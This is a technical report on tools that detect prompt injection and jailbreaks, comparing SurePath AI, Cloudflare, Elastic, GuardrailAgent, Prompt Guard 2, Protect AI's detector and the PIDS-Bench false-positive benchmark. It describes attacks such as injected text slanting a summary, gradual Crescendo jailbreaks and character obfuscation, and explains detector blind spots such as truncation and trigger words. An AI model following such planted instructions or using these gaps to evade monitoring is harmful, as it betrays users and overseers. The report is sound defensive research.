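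SurePath AI's example of an interaction rated High is a prompt that contains Social Security numbers and an injection, sent to a medium-risk service that trains on user data. Under the published rules, the interaction would be rated High even without the injection.

The rating is therefore a poor guide to whether a prompt is an attack. It is closer to an estimate of how much the company could lose by sending the prompt, which is reasonable to measure if the main worry is leaked data. But an injection can also do harm through whatever the model can access, such as a mailbox. F5 says SurePath AI can trace agents' tool calls, but the published rating doesn't account for them. An administrator looking for injections would do better to filter on injection detections, which the product records separately.

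SurePath AI rates the reply more simply, using the highest of its ratings for service risk, harmful content and bias. It does not list a check for signs that an injection succeeded. If the hidden text made the chatbot leave a price increase out of its summary, the reply would probably still rate Low.

### What happens after the rating

Administrators can set a rating to trigger an action, such as blocking the prompt, removing sensitive data or requiring approval. They can't yet change the thresholds or the weight of each factor.

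SurePath AI's *Sensitive Data policy* has a separate setting for injections, which applies whatever the overall rating. Administrators can ignore, monitor or warn about injections, and in some releases they can also block them. For a company's private models, the product can warn about an injection but not block it. The recommended starting point is a warning, which the user sees while the request continues. SurePath AI says most organisations start with warnings and later take stronger action for higher-risk groups.

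A warning could be useful in the supplier example, since the employee doesn't know about the hidden text, but it would be less useful against an employee who typed the attack on purpose.

SurePath AI has published no accuracy figures for its injection detector, intent classifier or ratings. F5's announcement cites "up to 98.2% security efficacy in independent testing", but that figure is for the protection F5's platform applies as a model runs, not for SurePath AI's ratings.

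### Cloudflare's topics

Cloudflare's AI prompt protection sorts employees' prompts into topics but does not give an overall rating. Cloudflare launched it in August 2025 for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity (*Beyond the ban*, 2025). Content topics cover what is in the prompt, such as passwords or source code, and intent topics cover what the user wants from the model.

Cloudflare illustrates the difference with two prompts about personal data. In one, a user gives a home address and asks for the nearest grocery store, so the prompt contains the personal data. In the other, the user asks for Jane Doe's address and date of birth, so the personal data would be in the response. A company could block the second kind of prompt for its engineers but allow it for its human resources staff, who may need such data for their work. Such a rule depends on the prompt's topic, which a rating of Medium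 would not show.

Cloudflare's *Configure detection entries* lists five content topics and three intent topics. The closest to prompt injection is the intent topic for jailbreaks, which covers attempts to get around AI security policies. Customers can also describe their own topics in ordinary language, according to Cloudflare's *Define custom topics for AI prompt protection* (2026). For example, a description of confidential merger talks can match a prompt that never mentions a merger or names the companies.

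Cloudflare says this tool uses Presidio to look for personal data, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 to look for jailbreaks and injections, and Llama 3 70B, a general language model, to handle a wide range of topics. Cloudflare acknowledges that text in a prompt can mislead the Llama model, the weakness of LLM judges described earlier. When that model fails to follow its instructions, the tool can use the categories of similar past prompts instead. Cloudflare claims that combining the models raises recall without reducing precision, but gives no figure for either.

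### Elastic's rules over logged prompts

Ayenson's *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows* describes a prototype proxy that Elastic, which sells software for searching and analysing logs, tried in 2024. The proxy forwards an application's requests to a model and logs each prompt with its reply. It also runs open-source analysis tools and adds their results to the log entry. One of them, LangKit, produces an injection score, and the prototype marks the entry as malicious if that score is above 0.4. Detection rules then search the log.

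The simplest rule flags an interaction if the prompt contains a suspicious phrase or the reply contains a refusal. Ayenson calls this "very brittle". A refusal is some evidence that a user attempted an attack, but it reveals only failed attempts, and models also refuse harmless requests. A slightly better rule raises an alert only when the same source produces at least two matches in a day.

Flagging a user only after two or more prompts trigger the detector can remove many false alarms. If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 10 prompts a day has a 9.6% chance of triggering it at least once that day, but only a 0.4% chance of triggering it two or more times. For a user who sends 50 prompts, the chances are about 40% and 9%, so the rule still treats busy users unfairly. It would be worse for a security researcher, because their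 questions resemble attacks every time.

In *Abusing AI interfaces*, a post for the monitoring company Datadog, Mooney writes that one toxic prompt might not signal an attack, but a pattern of them is worth watching. An attacker who succeeds on the first attempt won't trigger a rule that requires a pattern.

Ayenson also tried the prototype on a Crescendo conversation. OpenAI's content filter caught the first abusive prompt, but the conversation then changed direction and continued unblocked. Another tool, LLM Guard, labelled the conversation as sensitive, which Ayenson considered inaccurate, though he thought such scores might still help to track behaviour over several prompts. The resulting rule flags a session that has at least one match and a sensitivity score above 0.5. It looks for a word specific to the test conversation, among other things, so the example shows how to write such a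 rule but not whether it would catch other attacks. Ayenson describes the examples as contrived and reports no detection rates.

### Does checking the reply help?

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks that uses two agents based on a language model. The first agent compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, and then with summaries of 30 papers on jailbreak methods. If it finds nothing, the prompt goes to the protected model. The second agent compares that model's reply with about 900 replies from earlier jailbreaks and can block it before the user sees it.

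On the full set of jailbreaks against one model, the first agent caught 93.1%, and adding the second raised this to 93.9%. But many of those prompts would have failed anyway, so there was nothing harmful in the reply to catch. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on jailbreaks that did produce unsafe content. The table gives those results, with the false-positive rates from a different test on 1,000 harmless prompts in the last column:

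| Defence | Jailbreaks missed in the prompt | Share of the missed ones caught in the reply | Jailbreaks caught overall | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% | 0.1% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% | 1.6% |

Out of 1,000 working jailbreaks, GuardrailAgent would catch 863 in the prompt and about 22 more in the reply, and 115 would get through. Checking the reply helped, but was far from reliable as a second check. This may be partly because the jailbreaks that get past the first check are harder to detect. AutoDefense, which checks only replies, caught 47.3%, but this isn't comparable with the 15.9% caught by GuardrailAgent's reply check, because AutoDefense saw the replies to all the jailbreaks, including the easy ones.

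When the reply check catches an attack that the first agent missed, the system can also add the prompt to its collection of known jailbreaks. Starting with an empty collection and no outside material, the first agent reached a detection rate of 80% after about 90 attacks. It learned quickly from attacks built on a fixed template, but much less well from two methods that rewrite each prompt repeatedly.

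GuardrailAgent's false-positive rate was 16 times that of Llama Guard 4. Meta's Prompt Guard, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, flagged 0.6% of the harmless prompts. Some of GuardrailAgent's errors came from its stored examples. For instance, it flagged a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because the request resembled a stored "jailbreak" that was also about planning a trip. The harmless prompts were also fairly easy to classify. ChatGPT generated them, and only 100 of the 1,000 used role-play, which is common in jailbreaks.

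These results are for jailbreaks, not injection in general. The researchers did add injections to the jailbreak prompts to try to confuse the first agent, and its detection rate fell from 93.1% to 85.9% in the worst case. They did not test whether the second agent would recognise a reply altered by an injection. That is probably harder than recognising a successful jailbreak, which usually leaves forbidden content in the reply, while the slanted summary in Microsoft's scenario looks like any other summary. The three target models were also old and chosen for their weak safety protection, so the share of jailbreaks that get through may differ on current models.

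### The cost in time and privacy

GuardrailAgent took an average of 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and 3.6 seconds to check a reply. A user whose prompt passed the first check would wait more than 10 seconds on top of the model's response time. Most of the delay came from calls to an outside language model. At launch, Cloudflare forecast that each of its three models would classify at least nine in ten prompts in under a second.

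Rules that search a log afterwards, like Elastic's, add no delay themselves, but the user may already have the reply by the time they raise an alert. The analysis tools in Elastic's proxy run while the user waits, and Ayenson warns that each extra check interrupts the natural flow of a conversation.

Finding patterns across a session also requires keeping a record of it. Cloudflare attaches a conversation ID to each logged prompt so investigators can reconstruct the whole exchange. According to SurePath AI's *Reading User Activity events*, administrators see each user's name and email address next to the intent, the risk level and, where available, the full prompt and reply. They can search up to 30 days of prompts for particular words. The company encrypts stored conversations and keeps them indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit (SurePath AI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*).

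This means that a tool bought to find attacks also lets administrators read what colleagues have asked a chatbot about their health, their pay or their manager. There are several ways to reduce the intrusion, and most of them also make investigation harder:

- SurePath AI's customers can stop individual administrators from opening conversations, although those administrators still see the other details.
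- In Cloudflare's *Logging options*, saving prompts and replies is a choice for each policy, and the customer's key encrypts them. Large customers can instead export complete copies of requests, but Cloudflare encrypts those only in transit.
- Cloudflare's AI Gateway saves prompts and replies by default. Developers can now keep only details such as the model, the cost and the number of tokens, according to Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026). Nobody can recognise a gradual jailbreak from those.
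- GuardrailAgent has a mode that keeps no raw text. If it is learning from its mistakes, it stores summaries or numerical representations of the prompts.
- Microsoft's insider-risk product can use a person's AI activity in a risk score, but it replaces names with pseudonyms by default (Microsoft (2024)). An analyst can then follow one user's pattern without knowing at first who it is.

In Germany, logging can also affect whether employees get a say in how a company introduces AI. On January 16, 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court ruled that a works council, which represents a company's employees, had no right of co-determination in a dispute over tools such as ChatGPT (LexBlog). Freshfields thinks the ruling applies only where the employer can't find out which employees use the tools and how, and expects the works council to have a say where the employer can. Covington (2026) advises that co-determination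 rights are often central when an AI system can monitor employees, but stresses that each case needs its own analysis. A log that shows names next to prompts gives the employer this information, so a German company would probably need its works council's agreement before turning one on.

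## Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector

Some of the tools in the previous section rely on small classifiers that another company trained. Cloudflare's monitoring of employees' prompts, for example, uses Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and Elastic's prototype used LLM Guard, a library of scanners from the security company Protect AI. One of those scanners runs Protect AI's injection detector. Anyone who accepts the licences can download and test both detectors. Their developers, unlike Cloudflare and SurePath AI, have published accuracy figures.

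### From text to score

Both detectors are versions of DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that reads text but doesn't write it. Meta and Protect AI fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on their own labelled examples. The finished detector scores a prompt in five steps:

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary.
2. The network replaces each number with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that it learned in training.
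3. A series of layers adjusts every vector in light of the tokens before and after it. The word "ignore" therefore ends up with one vector in a complaint about a neighbour's noise and another in an order to a chatbot.
4. A last layer reads the vector of a special token at the start, which has gathered information from the whole text, and computes two numbers called logits, one for "benign" and one for "malicious".
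5. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the system compares the probability of "malicious" with a threshold.

If the logits are *b* for benign and *m* for malicious, the calculation in the last step is:

`probability of malicious = e^m ÷ (e^b + e^m)`

Logits of −1 and 2 give a probability of about 0.95. Logits of 5 and 8 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the two logits.

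Meta's sample code picks the class with the larger logit. With two classes, this is the same as a threshold of 0.5, so an operator who wants a stricter or looser detector has to use the probability instead. In Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a short greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions scores 1.000. These are easy cases, and a detector can also give a score close to 0 to an attack it misses.

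Unlike an LLM judge, a classifier of this type produces only two numbers and doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't change its answer by telling it to respond differently. Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, makes this point in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, but adds that specially constructed input may still cause it to misclassify a prompt. For instance, odd spacing or broken-up words change the tokens the network receives. Meta modified the tokenizer in Prompt Guard 2 to resist this.

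### Texts longer than 512 tokens

Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of English. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel, so that the detector can find an attack anywhere in the text.

Splitting a text increases false alarms if a single flagged segment flags the whole text. If each segment has a 1% false-positive rate and errors are independent, a harmless 5,000-token report split into 10 segments has a 9.6% chance of being flagged. Splitting can also cut an attack in two, which is a reason to overlap the segments.

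The sample code for Protect AI's detector instead truncates the text at 512 tokens. LLM Guard's *Changelog* records the same truncation of long prompts from November 2023. Later versions of the library can also check a text sentence by sentence, which Protect AI describes as more accurate but slower.

Checking text in smaller pieces may help because harmless text can hide an attack from a classifier. The German software company deepset, which published an early injection detector, found that its first models often failed to flag prompts that combined an injection with a legitimate request. According to deepset's *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, this happened especially when the legitimate part had been in the training data. The company added such combinations to the training set. But checking each sentence separately removes the context that might show a suspicious sentence to be harmless.

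### What Meta counts as an attack

Meta narrowed its definition of an attack between Prompt Guard 1 and Prompt Guard 2. The first version classified text as benign, injection or jailbreak. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) defines an injection as text with "out of place" commands or instructions directed at a language model, such as a line on a web page asking for one product to be recommended over all others. A jailbreak is an explicit attempt to override the system prompt or the model's conditioning. Meta advised developers to filter outside material for both, but users' prompts only for jailbreaks, because users need some freedom in phrasing.

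Prompt Guard 2 has only two classes. Its model card (Meta, 2025) defines a malicious prompt as one that "explicitly attempts to override prior instructions", even if the prompt is harmless or unlikely to succeed. Meta dropped the separate injection label because it found the label's objective "too broad to be useful".

If the LinkedIn biography in the first section had merely asked any AI reading it to include a flan recipe, the request would still fit the first version's injection class, because it is an out-of-place instruction. But it doesn't explicitly override anything, so Prompt Guard 2 could correctly label it benign under Meta's definition. The same is true of a role-play jailbreak that never mentions the model's instructions, which may be one reason Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 48.5% of the jailbreaks in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

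A test that counts every planted instruction as an attack therefore covers more than Meta trained the model to find. The test is still fair to buyers, because Meta promises in the same card that the models detect both injections and jailbreaks, and its general definition of injection there doesn't require an explicit override. A low score is good evidence of a gap in protection, but weaker evidence that the training failed to do what Meta intended.

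### A penalty for being too sure

Training fits a classifier to labelled examples, usually by reducing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A harmless prompt given a 95% probability of being benign has a loss of about 0.05, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. Even when the model already labels a prompt correctly, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. It may become extremely confident about harmless prompts like those in its training data without learning much about harmless prompts in general.

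Meta added a second penalty, inspired by *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). Energy is a number that comes from the same two logits:

`energy = −ln(e^b + e^m)`

Larger logits give a lower energy, even when softmax turns them into the same probabilities. For example, logits of −1 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 8, but the first pair has an energy of about −2 and the second about −8. In the 2020 paper's example, an image classifier had a confidence of 1.0 for a familiar kind of image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar kind. The two images' energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

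The original method used this to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes how it added a penalty to the cross-entropy loss for unfamiliar examples whose energy fell below a chosen floor. The penalty was the square of the shortfall. With a floor of −5, an unfamiliar example at −8 would receive a penalty of 9, and one at −4 would receive no penalty.

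Meta applies its penalty to benign prompts with large negative energies. It seems to treat harmless prompts as the original method treated unfamiliar inputs, so that only attacks can reach very low energies, but the model card gives no formula and the details may differ. This makes sense for a detector because no training set can cover the variety of harmless prompts, while known attacks tend to resemble one another. Meta reports that the change reduces false positives on unfamiliar data.

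### Meta's figures

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their millions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). These counts exclude the table of token vectors. In Prompt Guard 1, which has the same base model as the 86M version, that table holds another 192 million parameters.

Meta tested the models on a private collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, drawn from different datasets than the training data:

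| Model | AUROC, English | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, English | AUROC, several languages | Time for 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

The first two rows show that a model can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a usable threshold. AUROC rose by only 0.011 between the versions, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about a fifth of attacks to nearly all of them. The older model scored about 1% of harmless prompts higher than most attacks.

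Meta credits the new loss function for the improvement. That is plausible, since the penalty targets this kind of error, but Meta also expanded the training data and changed the tokenizer. The model card reports no test that separates the effects of the three changes.

To get the 97.5%, Meta's researchers tuned the threshold until the false-positive rate was 1%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The card doesn't give the resulting threshold. A developer who copies the sample code uses 0.5 and may get a different balance of false positives and missed attacks.

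According to Meta's 2024 model card, Prompt Guard 1 caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in an unfamiliar set, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. On test data from the same sources as its training data, it caught 99.9% of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. It caught 71.4% of indirect injections hidden in documents, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Meta warned that none of these figures would match results on a particular application's traffic, and suggested a higher threshold or further fine-tuning for developers who couldn't accept 3–5% false positives.

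The 22M model is about five times as fast as the 86M model, but it isn't built on a multilingual base model, and its AUROC is lower outside English. Meta measured these speeds on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Hardware and software can affect speed as much as model size does. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* lists average times for the company's detector at an input length of 384, ranging from about 8 milliseconds on a GPU with optimised software to 421 milliseconds on an ordinary cloud server without optimised software.

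### Attacks prevented on AgentDojo

Meta also tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks while some of the tool results contain injections. A stricter detector prevents more attacks but also causes more tasks to fail, because a false alarm can block an e-mail or document the agent needs. Meta compared the detectors' attack prevention rates at the point where each reduced the agent's utility (its success at ordinary tasks) by 3%. Meta doesn't specify in the card whether that means three percentage points or 3% of the tasks the agent would otherwise complete.

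The prevention rate is not the same as recall. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that 3.3% of attacks succeeded with Prompt Guard 2 in place and 13.7% with Protect AI's detector. Those figures match Meta's prevention rates of 81.2% and 22.2% if about 17.6% of attacks succeed when there is no detector. The rate is therefore the reduction in successful attacks, and the large majority of attacks would have failed anyway. The last column below applies the same calculation to the other detectors:

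| Detector | Attack prevention rate | Attacks that succeed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 176 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 81.2% | 33 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 78.4% | 38 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 67.6% | 57 |
| Protect AI | 22.2% | 137 |
| deepset | 13.5% | 152 |
| LLM Warden | 12.9% | 153 |

The small Prompt Guard 2 performs almost as well as the large one here and takes about a fifth of the computing time. The gap between Meta's models and the others is large, but Meta chose the benchmark and ran the comparison. A detector that raises many false alarms on tool results would need a very high threshold to stay within the 3% limit. At that threshold, it would miss most attacks, even if it caught them at its normal setting.

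### Protect AI's detector and LLM Guard

Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for English prompts that doesn't detect jailbreaks. The company removed most jailbreaks from the training data because it agreed with Willison that they are a different kind of attack and thought they needed their own classifier (Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard*). After assembling a collection of more than 300,000 prompts, it trained the detector on public datasets and injections it wrote itself.

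The detector was 99.93% accurate on its evaluation data. On 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't trained on, its accuracy was 95.25%, its precision 91.59% and its recall 99.74%. The error rate was about 68 times as high on these unfamiliar prompts, and almost all the errors on them were false alarms. Protect AI doesn't state the false-positive rate, but the other figures imply that about half of the prompts were attacks and that the detector flagged around 9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the first section's example traffic of 100,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks, would produce about 9,300 false alarms.

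Protect AI advises against using its detector on system prompts because of false positives. These probably occur because a system prompt, like an injection, consists of instructions to a language model. Developers can avoid this by scanning the user's text before adding it to the rest of the prompt.

LLM Guard's scanner takes a threshold (0.5 in the documented example) and returns the text, a verdict on whether it is valid, and a risk score. When the library introduced risk scores in August 2023, 0 meant no risk and 1 meant high risk. From November 2023, the injection scanner calculated the score using both the model's output and the threshold. In May 2025, Protect AI changed the calculation again and marked the change as breaking, meaning users may need to adapt their code.

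A risk score that depends on the threshold differs from the model's probability. Suppose, as a hypothetical formula, that the score measures how far the probability lies between the threshold and 1. A prompt with a probability of 0.9 would have a risk score of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.5, but only 0.5 at a threshold of 0.8, although the model's probability is the same. Elastic-style rules that search stored scores for values above 0.4 could therefore behave differently after someone adjusts the scanner or updates the library. The scanner also used at least four models between September 2023 and April 2024, so old scores may come from a different model.

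### Mozilla's measurements

Mozilla.ai offers a library called any-guardrail that runs detectors from different developers in the same way, and it publishes test results for them. On its page *Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's model does very badly on one dataset and well on the other two. The pages for *Deepset* and *PIGuard*, a detector designed to avoid false alarms, give results on the same data:

| Detector | F1 on deepset's prompts | Harmless NotInject prompts flagged | Gandalf attacks caught |
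|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.24 | 3.2% | 97.3% |
| PIGuard | 0.80 | 8.4% (flagged as contaminated) | 95.5% |
| deepset's detector | 0.99 (flagged as contaminated) | 70.5% | 88.4% |

The columns differ partly because they use different metrics. NotInject contains only harmless prompts, so a low number is good. In *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai says two scores can be compared only if they share the same data, labels, metric, threshold policy and test software. Readers can therefore compare detectors within a column but not across columns.

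The low F1 on deepset's prompts mainly reflects missed attacks. If Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, an F1 of 0.235 means a recall of 13%, and even at 50% precision, recall would be only 15%. Differing definitions of an attack probably explain most of the misses. Deepset defines an injection as any prompt that tricks a model into writing something its provider clearly didn't intend, such as hate speech. According to *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) by HiddenLayer, another security company, the set consists mainly of prompts meant to provoke politically biased statements. Such a prompt need not override any instruction, so it may be benign by Meta's narrower definition. HiddenLayer recommends using the dataset with caution.

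NotInject tests whether a detector reacts to suspicious words alone. To build it, *InjecGuard* (2024) compared a collection of injections with ordinary prompts and picked out words much more frequent in the injections. After unsuitable words were removed, language models wrote harmless prompts containing the rest. Prompt Guard 2's low false-positive rate on NotInject fits the aim of its loss function. The exact figures for all three detectors are multiples of 1/95, which suggests that the test may have used 95 prompts, in which case Prompt Guard 2 flagged three. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

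The Gandalf prompts come from a public game by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. Many players presumably try to cancel the model's instructions, which is what Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to recognise. Similar prompts may also have been in its training data, since Meta used open-source attack datasets that it doesn't list. The absence of a contamination warning therefore doesn't prove that the test was new to the model.

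deepset's own detector shows the opposite pattern. It scores almost perfectly on prompts from the dataset deepset trained it on, but flags seven in ten of the harmless NotInject prompts. Someone who chose a detector by the first column alone would get the one with by far the most false alarms.

In the blog post cited earlier, Mozilla.ai also tested Protect AI's detector on indirect injections. The detector caught 58% of those in e-mails and 4% of those in tables, far below the 99.74% in Protect AI's own test. Its precision was 70% on e-mails and 25% on tables. This implies that it flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless prompts in both cases, which for tables is several times the rate at which it flagged attacks.

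The test's good results are less certain than its bad ones because the attacks were inside e-mails or tables, while the harmless examples were ordinary chat prompts. A detector that flagged every table would have had perfect recall on the table attacks without recognising any injections. PIGuard, which Mozilla.ai considered the most consistent detector, caught 96% of the attacks in e-mails and 94% in tables, but it might do less well if the test included harmless e-mails and tables.

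### Meta's case for using it anyway

Meta acknowledges that Prompt Guard can't stop every adaptive attacker, especially since anyone can download the model and look for its weaknesses. Some attacks are also too specific to an application for one general model to detect, Meta says. In its 2024 model card, it nevertheless describes the detector as "typically" worthwhile.

The first is that less motivated attackers fall back on common techniques that are easy to detect. Detecting these attempts also helps an operator find repeat offenders and patterns of misuse, even if a more determined attacker gets through. The results on Gandalf give this argument limited support.

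Meta's other reason is that an attack has to get past both the detector and the model behind it. If the detector missed 10% of attacks and the model resisted 90%, 1% would succeed, provided the two failed independently. Meta thinks the combination may do even better, because the elaborate prompts that defeat a model's safety training tend to be easier for a small classifier to spot. That seems likely for long jailbreaks with a recognisable style, but less so for a short, polite instruction hidden in a supplier's e-mail, which the detector may pass as ordinary text and the model may follow as a reasonable request.

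*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta uses in production, which combines Prompt Guard 2 with a scanner for insecure code and an auditor that reads an agent's reasoning. The auditor looks for signs that the agent has moved away from the user's goal, so it may notice an injection even when the text doesn't look like one. The researchers still called the auditor experimental.

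## PIDS-Bench and the blocking of harmless prompts

A programmer might ask a chatbot whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. The question is harmless, but "ignore" is also a common word in injections, and *InjecGuard* reports that Protect AI's detector labelled a similar question an injection.

Such questions are called hard-benign prompts, which are harmless but resemble an attack in wording or form. Other examples are a question about how prompt injection works, a request for help with writing a system prompt, and an ordinary instruction that begins by giving the model a role. Few customers of the shop in the earlier examples would send these prompts, but the staff of a security company might send them often.

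### Trigger words

A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks in its training data from the harmless prompts. If "ignore" is common in the attacks and rare elsewhere, relying on that word reduces the training loss, even though the word alone doesn't make a prompt an attack.

*InjecGuard* looks for this shortcut in the attention weights, which control how much each token influences the others. For the programmer's question, Protect AI's detector concentrated its attention on "ignore". This is only suggestive, since a high weight doesn't prove that the word decided the verdict. The paper also tests a detector of its own more directly, by giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. The detector labelled some of them as attacks, although a single token can hardly amount to one.

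NotInject, their set of harmless prompts containing such trigger words, has 339 prompts, divided equally between those with one, two and three. They ran the same detectors on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks:

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset's detector | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
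| Protect AI's detector | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as an LLM judge | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The gap between the first two columns is a better measure of the trigger-word effect than the NotInject figure alone. Prompt Guard 1 flagged almost everything in NotInject, but it also flagged nearly three quarters of the ordinary prompts. The test may have counted the model's broad injection label, which Meta advised developers not to apply to users' prompts. Protect AI's detector flagged NotInject prompts at about three times the rate of ordinary prompts.

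Llama Guard 3's low rate on NotInject means little, because it rarely flags anything and caught only 28% of the attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives NotInject results for several newer safety classifiers. Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, which fits the trigger-word explanation. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none.

To correct their own detector, the InjecGuard researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless prompts around the tokens that the detector had mislabelled. They retrained the detector from scratch with these prompts included. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks. Continuing to train the existing model instead lowered the rate only to 31.9%.

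GPT-4o mini had also written NotInject, apparently from the same instructions, so the detector may partly have learned a style of writing. The detector, renamed *PIGuard* in the 2025 version of the paper, still raises many false alarms on other kinds of harmless text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, it flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. One was a short message confirming a password change, which contains no instruction but scored 1.00. On a related set of outputs, removing the field names and leaving only the values cut the false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, so the detector was reacting to format as well as vocabulary.

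### How PIDS-Bench works

NotInject's makers acknowledge that it may not capture the variety of real harmless prompts, especially in fields such as medicine and finance. In PIDS-Bench, published in September 2026, Shire and Kim added harmless prompts from public collections, none of them written to test a detector.

They tested seven detectors in three groups:

- They trained three detectors themselves. One is a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs, and the others are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller language model.
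- Two are published injection detectors, from Protect AI and deepset.
- Prompt Guard 2 86M and Llama Guard 3-1B serve as broad-safety comparisons.

They also ran a list of keyword and pattern rules as a lower bound.

The main collection has 35,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them attacks. Shire and Kim used 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for the ordinary test. They kept all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of this split, so that no detector of theirs could train on a near-copy of a test prompt. Five further sets test particular weaknesses:

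| Test set | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-benign | 1,472 | Harmless prompts that resemble attacks |
| Obfuscated | 405 | Attacks with disguised characters |
| Domain shift | 2,000 | Attacks and harmless text about medicine, law, finance and code |
| Structural shift | 1,998 | Attacks and hard-benign prompts in altered formats |
| Balanced subtypes | 2,297 | Six types of attack in similar numbers, plus harmless prompts |

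The sets are frozen, and each file has a published checksum, so anyone can confirm that a copy is identical to the original.

Shire and Kim selected 872 of the hard-benign prompts from three public collections by topic, such as security, instructions or prompt design, without looking at any detector's scores. The other 600 were written as worst cases and include explanations of attacks, role-play and technical documentation. Shire judged 197 of a sample of 200 to be harmless, and a second annotator, who could not see those labels, disagreed about only one. Mislabelled attacks should therefore add at most one or two percentage points to the false-positive rates. But Shire marked only 129 of the 200 as security-related, so describing the set that way is somewhat loose.

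Shire and Kim fixed the thresholds before the stress tests began. The main results use the default threshold for each published detector and 0.5 for the three new ones, whose results are averaged over five training runs from different random starting points. For those three, Shire and Kim also report results at the threshold that gave the best F1 on the validation prompts.

The paper compares thresholded results only within each group of detectors, its own and the published ones. Its own detectors were trained on data from the same sources as the ordinary test, while the published ones were tested on unfamiliar data at a threshold chosen for another purpose. A difference in F1 between the groups may therefore have little to do with detector quality.

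### A high F1 and a third of harmless prompts blocked

The table separates the public prompts from the purpose-written ones:

| Group | Detector | F1, ordinary test | Public hard-benign prompts flagged | Written hard-benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the benchmark | Word-count model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| | DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| | DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
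| Published injection detectors | Protect AI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| | deepset | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Broad-safety comparisons | Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| | Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The DeBERTa detector has the best F1 and flags only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test, but it flags 31.4% of the public hard-benign prompts. An operator could not tell this from the ordinary test. Even at a stricter threshold that flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, the detector catches 98.4% of the attacks.

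The keyword rules also flagged harmless prompts. They caught 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test and raised no false alarms there, but they flagged 22.9% of the hard-benign set.

The word-count model is easy to inspect because every word has a single weight. "Tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" are among the words with the largest weights towards an attack. Words about overriding instructions appear in 22.7% of the public hard-benign prompts, and words about systems, tools or context appear in 39.2%. The model gave an attack probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Shire and Kim suspect that the two larger models learned similar associations, but they did not test this directly.

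A prompt's form also affects how often it is flagged. The DeBERTa detector flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that assign a role, set up a fictional situation or order the model to run something, compared with 24.7% of the others.

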